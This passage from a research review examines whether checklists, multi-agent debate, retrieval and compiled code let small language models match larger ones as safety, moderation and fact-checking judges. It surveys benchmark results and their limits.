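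With the hand-written checks, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus each passed between 95.8% and 100% of correct reports. When the same three judges rated reports on a vague scale of 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. This is some of the best evidence that structure can make models interchangeable. Haiku is cheaper than Opus, but it is not a 4-billion-parameter model, so the result may not carry over to the smallest judges. Whoever wrote the checks also knew which problems had been planted, and nobody has that knowledge about real reports.

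Splitting the judgment seems to have contributed little. When Sonnet read the six hand-written checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 97.9% of correct reports and still caught every flaw. The improvement came from telling the judge what to look for. Without any checks, Sonnet passed every report that had missed a problem, because it had not been told to check for completeness.

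On RAGTruth, a set of answers that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their sources, the checklist format made Sonnet reject many more faithful answers. With one open question, Sonnet passed 80.6% of the faithful answers and caught 88.1% of the unfaithful ones. With ten general checks, it caught 95.0% of the unfaithful answers but passed only 41.2% of the faithful ones. With the same ten checks written as one paragraph, it passed 75.0% of the faithful ones. Several checks forbade any inference beyond the source, and a good answer that draws on several passages nearly always makes a small one. A judge that considers everything together can overlook a small inference, but when every check must pass, that inference is enough to fail the answer. On the security task, loosening this rule to allow one failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed a generated checklist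 from 5.6% to 69.4%.

Asgari and colleagues found that asking a model to review and improve the checklist usually made it worse. After such reviews, the share of correct reports that passed the hand-written checks fell from 97% to 6%. To see why, they divided the responsibility for each failed report equally among the checks that had failed it. They proved that this division equals the Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit among contributors. Of 186 checks that the reviewing models deleted, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only 2 had ever helped to fail a correct output.

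An organisation with a small judge should therefore work on the checks first. It should test them on correct examples as well as flawed ones, because the generated checklist above would still score 89% accuracy on a test set in which 90% of the reports are flawed.

### Debates and harm trees

The hate-speech rules reduce each answer to a yes or no before combining them. Two other designs keep more of the information, and both brought a fairly small model's performance close to a large one's.

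*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) splits the work by role instead of by condition. Its judge decides whether a chatbot's reply to a manipulative request is harmful. The scaffold first screens out plain refusals, strips distracting text and picks five safety aspects that fit the case. One copy of the model, the critic, then argues that the reply is harmful, and another, the defender, argues that it isn't. After at most three rounds, a third copy reads the whole exchange and gives a risk score from 1 to 10.

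They tested it on HAJailBench, a set of 11,100 human-labelled replies built from 100 harmful goals, 12 attack methods and 11 target models. They measured agreement with the human labels using Cohen's κ, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | κ | Cost relative to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one direct prompt | 0.759 | 100% |
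| Qwen3-14B with the full scaffold | 0.733 | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B with the full scaffold | 0.653 | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B with the full scaffold | 0.644 | 30% |

The 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.520 without the debate or the other steps. Adding the screening, cleaning and five aspects, but not the debate, raised the score to 0.571. One round of debate raised it to 0.696 and three rounds to 0.733, while a fourth and fifth round lowered it slightly. Most of the benefit therefore came from the debate, and the five aspects added only about 0.01 once the debate was in place.

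These are large gains from scaffolding alone, with no fine-tuning. But the strongest result needs a model above the usual size limit for "small", and the full scaffold cost about seven times as much as the stripped-down version. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, judged without a debate, so nobody knows how far ahead it would be with one. Lin and colleagues also did not specify how close a result had to be to count as a match. The labelling may also have favoured GPT-4o. Further annotators re-examined a label only when the scores from the first human annotator, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model were more than 2 points apart, so the first annotator's mistakes stayed in the data when both models made them too.

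An older design, *SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), judges whether a chatbot should comply with a request. A model lists who could be affected, what might harm or benefit them, and how likely, serious and immediate each effect would be. A formula then multiplies each effect's weights for type of action, likelihood, extent and immediacy, and adds up the results, with harms positive and benefits negative. Li and colleagues fitted the formula's 28 weights to 500 labelled requests. In the fitted version, a benefit counted for 7.6% as much as a comparable harm. Anyone who finds that too strict can change the number without retraining a model.

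Two 8-billion-parameter models wrote the lists. The system's average F1 was 81.2, compared with 81.6 for GPT-4 and 71.7 for WildGuard, a model trained to give the verdict directly. The average somewhat overstates the system's performance, because more than half of the requests came from a collection of unsafe ones, where false alarms are impossible. On the test set that included harmless requests, WildGuard outscored the system by 0.8 points on ordinary requests and 5.9 on adversarial ones. WildGuard also took 0.22 seconds per request, compared with 6.12 for the system.

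The scaffold accounts for only part of the small models' performance, because much of their information about harm came from larger models. Li and colleagues had fine-tuned both 8-billion-parameter models on 18.5 million details that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other large models had written about roughly 19,000 requests.

### Can a small model follow the steps?

In *Humains-Junior*, Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron (2025) tried to separate the two contributions. They claim that a model with 3.8 billion parameters matches GPT-4o's factual accuracy on FACTS Grounding. In this benchmark, a model answers questions using only a supplied document, and three large models check whether the document supports the answer. It therefore tests writing supported answers, which is a related but different task from judging whether a claim has support.

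The scaffold is a prompt that tells the model to analyse the question before it answers, and to compare what it already believes with what the document establishes. One question was which bedside cot is best for a new baby, and the document was a review of ten cots. Without the scaffold, the model named one product as the best, but with it, the model noted that the review doesn't name a best cot and described the choices.

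The researchers also fine-tuned the model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, on 300 million tokens of their company's customer conversations, in which larger models had worked through the same steps. They then tested all four combinations on 500 questions:

| | No scaffold | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.0% | 58.5% |
| Fine-tuned model | 55.0% | 72.7% |

The scaffold alone added 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and fine-tuning alone added nothing. Together they added 17.7 points, 14.2 more than the sum of their separate effects. The original model probably couldn't follow the procedure reliably until fine-tuning taught it to. The results for GPT-4o-mini are consistent with this. Without fine-tuning, its score on 100 questions fell from 67.3% to 62.3% when it got the scaffold.

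The small model matches GPT-4o only by a loose standard. GPT-4o scored 73.5% on the same 500 questions, and the 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.5 to +4.1 points, which is within a margin of 5 points but not 3. Yaron and colleagues justify the wider margin partly with scores from their own runs, so they may not have set it in advance. The results also varied across the three checking models. With Claude as the checker, GPT-4o scored 87.8% and the small model 75.2%, but with GPT-4o as the checker, GPT-4o scored 69.0% and the small model 77.6%. The overall scores look equal partly because these opposite differences cancel out.

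GPT-4o had no scaffold in that comparison. With one, it scored 85.3% on the first 100 questions, a gain of 7 to 12 points depending on which of two reported baselines is correct. If both models had the scaffold, GPT-4o would probably be well ahead again.

### Using the smaller questions to find doubtful cases

A scaffold doesn't have to improve every verdict to be useful. It could instead show which cases need a person or a larger model.

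Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested this on 142,658 online comments, each labeled with the share of readers who found it toxic. A cheap commercial decision model answered ten questions about each comment in one call. One was whether the comment was toxic, and six others covered particular kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults. Yadav measured the model's uncertainty on those six as their average entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to yes. Entropy is highest when p is 0.5.

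This average ranked comments that divided readers above less disputed ones 75% of the time. The model's uncertainty about the main question did so 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. On a smaller, balanced sample, the advantage shrank to 61% against 56%. Three further questions, about sarcasm, coded language and personal targets, hardly helped (52%), and the method also failed on a set of hate-speech comments from other platforms. For the method to work, the smaller questions have to cover what people disagree about.

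Which comments are worth sending to a person depends on how bad each mistake is, as well as on how much readers disagree. Yadav's main example assigns a penalty of 5 to leaving up a toxic comment, 1 to removing a harmless one and 0.5 to asking a person. If half of readers find a comment toxic, removing it has an expected penalty of 0.5, so asking a person gains nothing. If one in six do, removing it and leaving it up both have an expected penalty of about 0.83, and asking reduces that by 0.33. With these penalties, choosing comments by the average over the six questions was no better than choosing at random. Choosing by the model's ordinary uncertainty worked better, but largely by luck. The model overestimated toxicity, so its 50% corresponded to about 24% of readers, which is close to one in six.

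Sending doubtful cases to a larger model has a different limit, which is that the larger model may not be more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models with three fast commercial models on 5,003 judgments from seven benchmarks. The decision models were Jev and Perplexity's 27-billion-parameter Decider, which is unrelated to the 2-billion-parameter model of the same name. Each was significantly less accurate than a commercial model in at most 6 of 27 comparisons, and the commercial models cost 16 to 357 times as much. That held whether the commercial models judged one criterion at a time or a whole list at once.

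But the two kinds of judge made the same mistakes. On the errors that Jev was most confident about, the commercial models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Passing Jev's doubtful cases to one of them therefore beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with the ideal cut-off for what counts as doubtful. In the hate-speech test, sending the 20% of texts that Laya was least sure about to GPT-6 Sol gained about 2.5 points over Laya alone on MHS. On Dynamic it raised the score from 0.658 to 0.729, still far below the 0.897 that Sol scored alone, so such arrangements mainly save money.

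### When to split and when to ask directly

Splitting a judgment is most promising when a small model answers yes to almost everything and the policy contains a condition the model can judge well. Such a model can often judge who a text is about, or whether a message's recipient works for another company. Clause 7 in the office is a good candidate for this reason, and because its author already wrote it as a list of conditions.

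A direct question is the better default when the model already does reasonably well, when one of the conditions is as hard to judge as the whole (intent often is), or when people would forgive a small fault that breaks a strict rule. A developer can list the checks in a paragraph of the direct prompt instead of asking them as separate questions. If the model still flags too much or too little, moving its cut-off adds no time per message, whereas asking two questions roughly doubled the time per verdict for the local Qwen models.

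With about 200 labelled messages, a team can choose a cut-off for the direct question, then compare the direct question at that cut-off with the split version on a separate set. The split version is worth keeping only if it performs better or if reviewers need to know which condition decided a case. The component answers are useful to those reviewers but not reliable. With a log entry such as "abusive, but not aimed at anyone's identity", a reviewer knows which condition to check, but the model may have been wrong about whether the abuse targeted someone's identity.

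## Does looking up evidence or policy close the gap?

Looking up evidence nearly closes the gap in checking factual claims. In the few tests where a smaller and a larger model both had search, they scored about the same, although most of the large models were old. The evidence that looking up policy closes the gap in moderation is much thinner, and a model given the right rule can still misapply it.

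### From a search to a verdict

A retrieval-based judge indexes a collection of documents, turns the case into a query, ranks the results, inserts the best ones into the prompt and decides. If the results don't settle the case, it should abstain. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) describes a simple version that won a 2025 contest in checking real-world claims.

Their software first cuts the documents into chunks of up to 2,048 characters. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector (a list of numbers), so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. To check a claim, the software computes the claim's vector and finds the 40 nearest chunks. Many of these may repeat each other, so it picks ten of them one at a time, always taking the chunk with the highest value of

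0.75 × (similarity to the claim) − 0.25 × (similarity to the closest chunk already picked).

These ten chunks and the text around them, up to 60,000 characters, go into the prompt. Qwen3-14B then writes questions about the claim, answers them from the sources, and rates its agreement with each of four verdicts from 1 to 5. The system picks the verdict with the highest rating. One of the verdicts is "not enough evidence", so the system abstains only when the model rates that verdict highest. Other systems use a fixed rule that sends a case to a person when nothing in the collection is similar enough, because a search returns its nearest match even when that match is poor.

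The model's task depends on whether the collection holds evidence, policy clauses or past cases. If the search returns evidence, such as a news report, the model has to judge whether the text supports the claim. If it returns a policy clause, the model has to apply a general rule to a particular message. If it returns cases that people have already decided, the model has to judge which of them the new case resembles. In the office example, the search fetches clause 7, but it could also fetch the supplier's notice of 3 September or last year's decision about a similar email.

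### What a failed search costs

Suppose the search finds the right clause for 90% of messages. The model is right 95% of the time when it has the clause and 60% of the time when it doesn't. Overall accuracy is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.915, or 91.5%.

A model that never made a mistake when the search found the right clause would still reach only 96% accuracy. Raising the search's recall from 90% to 95% adds 1.75 points, about as much as raising the model's accuracy with the clause from 95% to 97%. Improving the search may well be easier than improving the model.

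But a larger model can use the same search. If the larger model is right 97% of the time when the search finds the clause and 70% of the time when it doesn't, its overall accuracy is 94.3%. To match that, the small model would need a search with 98% recall.

The result also depends on what the software does after a failed search. If it treats "no clause found" as "no breach", it misses every breach whose clause wasn't found, so the judge catches at most 90% of breaches. If it could detect every failed search and send those messages to a person, the judge would be 95% accurate on the remaining 90% of messages.

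### Checking a claim against a given document

The simplest tests of evidence give the judge a document, so it doesn't have to search for one. In LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 11 datasets, the judge decides whether the document supports a given claim. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced the benchmark along with a 770-million-parameter checker that reached GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost. Its developers trained the checker on synthetic examples they had made with GPT-4.

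An ordinary small model does much worse than a large one, even when both are given the relevant document. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored below the 405-billion-parameter version on all 11 datasets, with an average of 61 against 83.

Fine-tuning has closed most of this gap. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter checker on explanations from the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, and the checker outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3 across 12 tasks. By November 2026, the best published average on LLM-AggreFact was 79.5, from a 27-billion-parameter model, and a 9-billion-parameter model from the same developer scored 77.8. These scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a judge passes and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) asked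 an unnamed frontier model one plain question per claim on about a tenth of the benchmark, and the model scored 79.6.

Hobbs and Hinson also tested a scaffold, which their company sells, that combines the answers of that frontier model and two cheaper ones under a fixed rule. It scored 80.0 on the same sample, not significantly better than the frontier model alone, and it needed the frontier model's answer on about four claims in five.

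Models with similar average scores can make different errors. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared the decision model Jev with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims. Jev scored 73.3 at $0.05 per thousand claims, and Astra scored 73.8 at $8.93. But Jev passed 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra only 14.1%, so Jev would be worse at guarding against false statements. The test also doesn't establish that the two perform equally well overall, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from −5.6 to +4.5 points. Astra did almost no reasoning in this test, and because neither model's size is public, the two can be compared on price but not on scale.

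### When the judge has to find the evidence

SAFE, a 2024 system, scores the accuracy of long answers. According to *HalluLens* (2025), it splits an answer into individual facts and has GPT-3.5-turbo check each one with Google searches. Later systems do this with fewer calls. *VeriFastScore* (2025) presents an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to extract and check all the claims in a text at once. Its scores for individual answers correlate at 0.80 with those of the system it imitates, and it is 6.6 times as fast.

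*ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) provides the best evidence that search can replace scale. In its scaffold, Qwen3-4B plans the searches, summarises each article, combines the summaries, searches again if something is missing and then gives a verdict. The test used 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a set of real claims that fact-checking organisations had already investigated. Without evidence, Qwen3-4B was right on 52.0% of them and GPT-4o on 53.2%, both below the 61% they would have scored by calling every claim "refuted". With the scaffold, Qwen3-4B scored 76.4%.

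The table lists the comparisons in which the larger model also had retrieval. The contest score in the last two rows is the share of claims with both a correct verdict and adequate evidence.

| Set-up | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Putta and colleagues' scaffold, 100 claims | Qwen3-4B: 75% | Qwen3-32B: 76% |
| Scaffold against a model with a web search tool, 500 claims | Qwen3-4B: 76.4% | GPT-4o: 74.6% |
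| Ullrich and Drchal's pipeline, same passages | Qwen3-14B: 0.42 | GPT-4o: 0.40 |
| Ullrich and Drchal's pipeline, same passages | Qwen3-14B: 0.42 | Llama 3.1 70B: 0.39 |

The larger model did not clearly win any of these comparisons. GPT-4o had an unfair advantage in the second row, because its search could return the published fact-check of the claim, while the scaffold blocked anything published after the claim. But 100 claims are far too few to show that two models match. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, so part of the apparent benefit of retrieval may come from a year of progress in small models. The prompts can also favour one model. OpenAI's o4-mini scored only 67% in Putta and colleagues' scaffold, probably because they had written the prompts for Qwen.

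The small model also had to reason in writing. When Putta and colleagues switched off Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode but left the search running, its accuracy on the 100 claims fell from 75% to 54%. This may help explain why the older small models in Pandey's tests made poor use of the passages they received. Switching off reasoning made almost no difference to Ullrich and Drchal's 14-billion-parameter model, but their prompt still required it to write out questions and answers.

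Adding more evidence can make a model's judgments less accurate. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini check sentences from long answers. Its balanced accuracy was 55.3% with ten search snippets, 53.9% with twenty and 51.1% with passages from full web pages. When the scaffold instead rewrote the unresolved part of a sentence as a new query and searched again, balanced accuracy rose to 70.5%, and the share of unsupported sentences that the model caught rose from 16% to 52%. The choice of underlying model still mattered in the finished system, though not in the expected order. GPT-4o-mini averaged 64.8% across three benchmarks and the much stronger GPT-5.1 averaged 65.2%, while the open model Qwen3-235B reached 70.4%.

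### Policies and past cases in moderation

A short policy needs no search because all of it fits into the prompt. Several small models are trained to apply a policy given this way. Google's ShieldGemma, described in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), receives a text and a written policy and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. It classifies the text as a violation if "Yes" gets more than half. The policy-trained model from the hate-speech tests, presented in *CoPE* (2025), can run without a high-end graphics card.

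For longer policies, *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) describes a system that fetches the relevant passages before it judges a post. The system was about as accurate on hate speech as leading commercial systems. The developers could also change which groups the policy protected by editing its text, without retraining a model. Retrieval appeals to moderators mainly for this reason, since their rules change often.

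A system can also look up policy in the form of past cases. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for moderating posts on the social network Xiaohongshu that stir up hostility between men and women. A trained model called NoteCap first describes each post in a fixed format that keeps the most suspicious phrases word for word. The software then finds the 16 most similar posts among 40,000 that expert moderators have already rated as safe or as low, medium or high risk. Each of the 16 counts as one vote for its rating if its similarity to the new post meets that case's own threshold, which is stricter when the hostility is only implied. The new post gets the rating with the most votes, or a person decides if no case qualifies.

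This vote had an average recall of 84% across the four ratings. A 35-billion-parameter model that read the written policy reached 50%, and the same model with examples from the same library reached 65%. Counting the labels of similar cases therefore worked better than having a fairly large model read them, though the vote may have had better matches because it used NoteCap's descriptions to find them. In a simpler test with safe and unsafe posts, searching with NoteCap's descriptions caught 85% of the unsafe ones, compared with 65% when searching with the raw text of each post.

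Lu and colleagues then revised the policy, which changed the ratings of 20% of posts. With updated labels in the library, the vote's average recall fell only from 84% to 83%. Recall for a fine-tuned version of the 35-billion-parameter model fell from 77% to 66%, which is unsurprising if it had learned only the old ratings. Updating the library took no training, but someone had to re-rate about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases.

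None of this shows that a small moderator with retrieval matches a large one with the same retrieval. In the closest test, Lu and colleagues replaced NoteCap with GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Qwen 3.8 Max and kept the library and the vote. All three did slightly worse than NoteCap. But these models only described the posts and did not judge them, and NoteCap had probably written the library's descriptions, so its own descriptions would match them best.

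### Does the model use what it gets?

The main objection to all these systems is that a model can receive a document or a definition and ignore it. In hate-speech tests by Paschalides and colleagues, supplying a dataset's definition lowered agreement with that dataset's labels as often as it raised it.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested whether models rely on the evidence they cite. A model judged a claim and cited the sentences that supported its verdict. The researchers then deleted those sentences and asked again. A model that relied on them should now answer "not enough information". On claims about Wikipedia articles, Llama 3.1 8B kept 56% of its original accuracy after the first deletion and 32% after the fourth. GPT-4o-mini kept 45% and 22%. Some of this remaining accuracy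 is legitimate, since another sentence may support the same claim, but the models were probably also answering from memory.

A model that relies on its memory of a typical disclosure policy could apply a 30-day limit it saw in training when clause 7 of the office's policy sets a 90-day limit. This reliance on memory may seem harmless when the answer is right.

Training is one reply to the objection. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on paired examples, with and without the evidence, where the correct answer without it was "not enough information". The model then kept less than 1% of its accuracy after the first deletion, and between 4% and 8% on three other sets of claims. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 96.2% accuracy on the Wikipedia claims, compared with 95.7% for the paired training, but that model kept 89% of its accuracy after the deletion. An accuracy score therefore cannot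 show whether a judge uses its evidence. On claims about climate change, the paired training was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning (74.9% compared with 84.5%).

Deng and colleagues' remedy works for evidence, where deleting a sentence changes the right answer in a known way, but policies are harder. Zhang and colleagues asked models to flag online comments only if they had harmful intent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right more often overall than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B (92% against 75%) because it raised fewer false alarms, but it found only 25% of the comments with harmful intent, while Qwen found 52%.

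Voting on past cases also avoids the objection, because no model reads a policy. The moderators who rated the cases have already interpreted it. The method works only as long as new posts resemble old ones.

A team that puts a policy in the prompt can check whether it has any effect by swapping in a different one. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) gives a pair of policies for hate speech. One removes only posts that explicitly dehumanise people, and the other removes any slur or disrespectful remark, whatever the intent. A crude insult should stay up under the first and come down under the second. If the judge gives the same verdict both times, it is following its training rather than the policy.

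### Knowledge and interpretation

Retrieval can replace parameters when a model lacks a fact that someone has written down, such as whether a senator voted for a bill. On *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of short factual questions meant to test memory, models answer almost every question correctly once they can use tools.

Looking up evidence or policy cannot replace parameters when the model already has all the text it needs and the difficulty is interpreting it. For example, ShieldGemma's hate-speech policy forbids racial slurs but allows positive references to a protected group. When members of a group affectionately use a slur for themselves, both rules seem to apply, and fetching the policy again won't settle which should take precedence. Deciding whether the engineer's email gives "usable detail" requires the same kind of interpretation. A past decision on a similar email might help,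 but the model would still have to identify how the two emails are alike.

A larger model may not help with these judgments either. ExpertQA, a part of LLM-AggreFact, contains answers to specialists' questions. The six leading systems in Hobbs and Hinson's comparison all scored between 59% and 61% on it, barely better than guessing, and the frontier model scored 60% on its sample, even though every judge had the document. Either judging whether the document supports an answer is too hard for all of them, or the labels reflect readings that other people would dispute.

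A team can find out which errors come from the search by inserting the correct clause or document by hand for a few hundred labelled cases. A better index or query could prevent the errors that disappear, without a larger model. For the errors that remain, the team can try training, a larger model or a clearer policy.

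## Do code, rules and solvers close the gap?

Code, rules and solvers close the gap for any part of a judgment that code can take over completely, because every model then gets the same result. Models still differ in how well they read the text. In two sets of experiments, moving work into code cut the difference between a weaker and a stronger model by more than half. One set was unrelated to safety, and strong models wrote most of the code in both.

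### From text to facts to verdict

In these systems, the model turns a text into a short list of facts, and code or a logic solver draws the conclusion. Suppose a shop wants to check whether its staff wrongly refuse returns. Customers may cancel an online purchase up to 14 days after delivery, unless the shop made the goods to the customer's specifications. One customer writes that she ordered a desk on 1 March, in the walnut finish from the shop's list, and that it arrived on 6 March. On 19 March she told the shop she was sending it back, and the shop refused.

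| Step | Done by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | Model | 6 March |
| Date of withdrawal | Model | 19 March |
| Made to her own specifications? | Model | No |
| Did the shop refuse? | Model | Yes |
| Days from delivery to withdrawal | Code | 13 |
| Right to withdraw (14 days or fewer, and not made to specification) | Code | Yes |
| Wrongful refusal (right to withdraw, and the shop refused) | Code | Yes |

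If the model mistakes the order date for the delivery date, the code correctly subtracts 1 March from 19 March and gets 18 days. The customer then seems to have no right to withdraw, and the judge approves a wrongful refusal. The judge makes the same mistake if the model treats a finish from a standard list as the customer's own specification. The rule is correct in both cases, and a reviewer who sees only "18 days" in the log has no reason to doubt that figure.

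Some extraction errors do no harm. If the model reads the delivery date as 7 March, the count is 12 days and the verdict stays the same, so small errors in dates matter mainly near the limit. Code can also reject some bad extractions, such as a date that doesn't occur in the message, but this check would accept 1 March, which does occur there.

The exception takes only a few characters of code. Deciding whether it applies to this desk takes as much understanding as it did before.

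### Scaffolds that strong models write

The largest test of this approach is the scaffold-writing experiment by Qian and colleagues, which used questions about what story characters believe and want rather than safety tasks. The strong model (the builder) got 195 labelled questions, 5% of the total, and a way to call the weaker model (the target). The builder could write any kind of scaffold, from a better prompt to a program that never calls the target. A person then ran the finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions. The final score may have included the 195 samples, but they could have raised it by only about a point.

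The questions came from four existing tests. BigToM questions are about a character who may or may not have seen something change. Hi-ToM questions are about beliefs about other people's beliefs, such as "where does Anna think Ben will look for the keys?" MMToM-QA questions are about what a person wants or believes, given what they do around the house, and MuMA-ToM questions are similar but involve several people who interact.

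| Set-up | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, bare | 0.488 |
| GPT-5.4, bare | 0.619 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, mean of 57 scaffolded runs | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, best run | 0.912 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, scaffold designed by people | 0.939 |
| Gemini-3.5-flash, bare | 0.761 |
| Gemini-3.5-flash, same scaffold designed by people | 0.941 |

All 57 runs beat the bare GPT-5.4-mini, meaning the model without a scaffold, but scores depended heavily on which model built the scaffold. Scaffolds built by GPT-5.5 averaged 0.875, while those built by Grok-0.1 averaged 0.563, below the bare GPT-5.4. Beating GPT-5.4 is also the easiest test of the claim that structure replaces scale, because GPT-5.4 had no scaffold.

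The last three rows, which cover UserHarness, are better evidence. Researchers designed this scaffold for questions of this kind, and it reconstructs what each character saw, wanted and believed. It reduced the gap between GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash from 27 points to 0.2. With 3,900 questions, chance could shift that difference by roughly a point either way, so the two models match within a margin of 2 points, although nobody set a margin in advance. Gemini-3.5-flash is not one of the largest models, so the result doesn't show that UserHarness would bring GPT-5.4-mini level with those.

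### What the good scaffolds had in common

All 57 scaffolds forced the target's answer into a readable format. In 54 of them, code identified which test a question came from and routed it to a prompt or program for that test. Qian and colleagues credit much of the improvement to these two steps and to code that answers questions outright. Because nearly every scaffold used both steps, comparing scaffolds can't show how much either contributed.

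The effects of other techniques varied more. Scaffolds that handled negated questions ("which is *least* likely?") specially scored 9 points higher on average than those that didn't, and scaffolds that first extracted facts into a fixed structure scored about 5 points higher. Telling the target to reason step by step made almost no difference. The seven scaffolds with an extra pass to verify answers scored about 10 points lower. Different builders chose different techniques, so some of these differences may come from the builders' general ability.

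In 18 runs with records of how the scaffold answered each question, accuracy rose with the share answered by code or fixed rules (r = 0.72), but the same caution applies. One scaffold built by Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.870 with 46% of its answers from code, while one built by GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.749 with 75%. The amount of code was only weakly correlated with accuracy (r = 0.22), and more code helps only if the builder has understood the task.

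One of the tests, BigToM, has a shortcut. Its questions come from templates, and their wording often reveals whether the character saw the change, which is enough to settle the answer. Code answered about 94% of BigToM questions, and GPT-5.5's scaffolds got every one right. Qian and colleagues argue that finding such regularities is part of a builder's skill. That is reasonable in a contest between builders, but a safety judge that relied on a template would fail as soon as people wrote in their own words. The shortcut does not explain the whole gain, because GPT-5.5's scaffolds also raised GPT-5.4-mini's average on the other three tests from 0.48 to 0.83.

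The remaining errors were mostly in questions that are hard to turn into rules. The eight strongest scaffolds got 99.9% of Hi-ToM questions right when no belief was involved, 81% with one level of belief and 70% with four. They also did worse when characters deceived each other. Some safety judgments also require reasoning about beliefs. For example, a judge deciding whether a message is manipulative has to work out what the sender wants the reader to believe.

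### The effect of headroom

Headroom is the share of cases that a model gets wrong without a scaffold, and so the most that a scaffold could gain. Five builders wrote scaffolds for both GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash, with these average results:

| | Mini, bare | Mini, scaffolded | Gemini, bare | Gemini, scaffolded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Hi-ToM | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
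| MMToM-QA | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| MuMA-ToM | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| All four | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The gains were larger where there was more room to improve (r = 0.75). This is partly arithmetic, since a model that is right 98% of the time can gain at most 2 points. The scaffolds removed a similar share of each model's errors, about 51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 46% for Gemini. The weaker model therefore gained more points mainly because it had made more mistakes.

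Scaffolds also lowered scores where the model had little room to improve. Every builder's scaffolds lowered Gemini's average on at least one test, and its average fell in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and test. GPT-5.4-mini's average never fell. A faulty rule or an awkward prompt does much more harm when the model would otherwise have been right.

With scaffolds on everything, the gap fell from 27 points to 12. If Gemini's owner used scaffolds only on the two tests where they helped, Gemini would average 0.89 and the gap would be 14 points.

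### Turning a safety policy into a program

Code is a natural fit for policies whose rules depend on one another. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark of how well models apply a written safety policy, found ten frontier models and five specialised guard models "far from reliable", especially on these policies. Evaluating each rule separately helped.

*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) goes further and has a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, compile the whole policy into a program. Opus writes narrow questions for a small model, functions that extract or count things exactly, and Python code that combines the results. It runs the program on labelled cases, traces each wrong verdict to a question or a line of code, and revises it. Other copies of Opus invent cases where the program is likely to depart from the policy, and a separate copy labels them. The small model answers the questions during this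 process too, so a question that is too hard for it causes an error, and Opus can reword or split the question.

They tested this on four tasks, such as deciding whether a support agent was right to pass a customer on to a human. GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest model, averaged 0.53 with a plain prompt and 0.83 with the compiled programs. It trailed Gemini 3.5 Flash by 26 points on average with automatically improved prompts, and by 9 with compiled programs for both models.

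The comparison with much larger models is less favourable. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, averaged 0.82 with the programs written for nano. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.89 and 0.87 with the plain policy and extended reasoning. Two bigger open models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3-235B, came closer at 0.86 and 0.85. Mazza and Levi, of the company Plurai, call those two "comparable" to the large models, but the test sets had only 71 to 286 cases each, too few to establish a match within a few points. All the open models had at least 10 billion parameters in total.

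The programs made verdicts more consistent. Over five runs of one task, the two bigger open models changed their answer on 5% to 7% of cases, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5 and 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Switching off the open models' reasoning probably accounts for some of that consistency.

One error in an early version of the programs came from the wording of a question to the model. The escalation policy requires a handover to a human once a customer has raised the same unresolved request three times, not counting messages that add important new information. One customer asked for a refund on a blender that hadn't arrived, then reported that the tracking page now showed a signed delivery, then asked again. The second message shouldn't have counted, but the question defined "new information" too narrowly, so the model counted three requests instead of two, and the code correctly applied the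 rule to the wrong count.

The other error was in the code. An automated critic had rejected a two-sentence fitness message for supposedly containing three statements joined by semicolons. The message did break a one-sentence limit, but the critic's reason was false, and the policy counts a verdict with a false reason as a mistake. The code accepted the verdict because it checked only that the message had more than one sentence. A more capable small model would not have helped, because the code never had the model check the reason.

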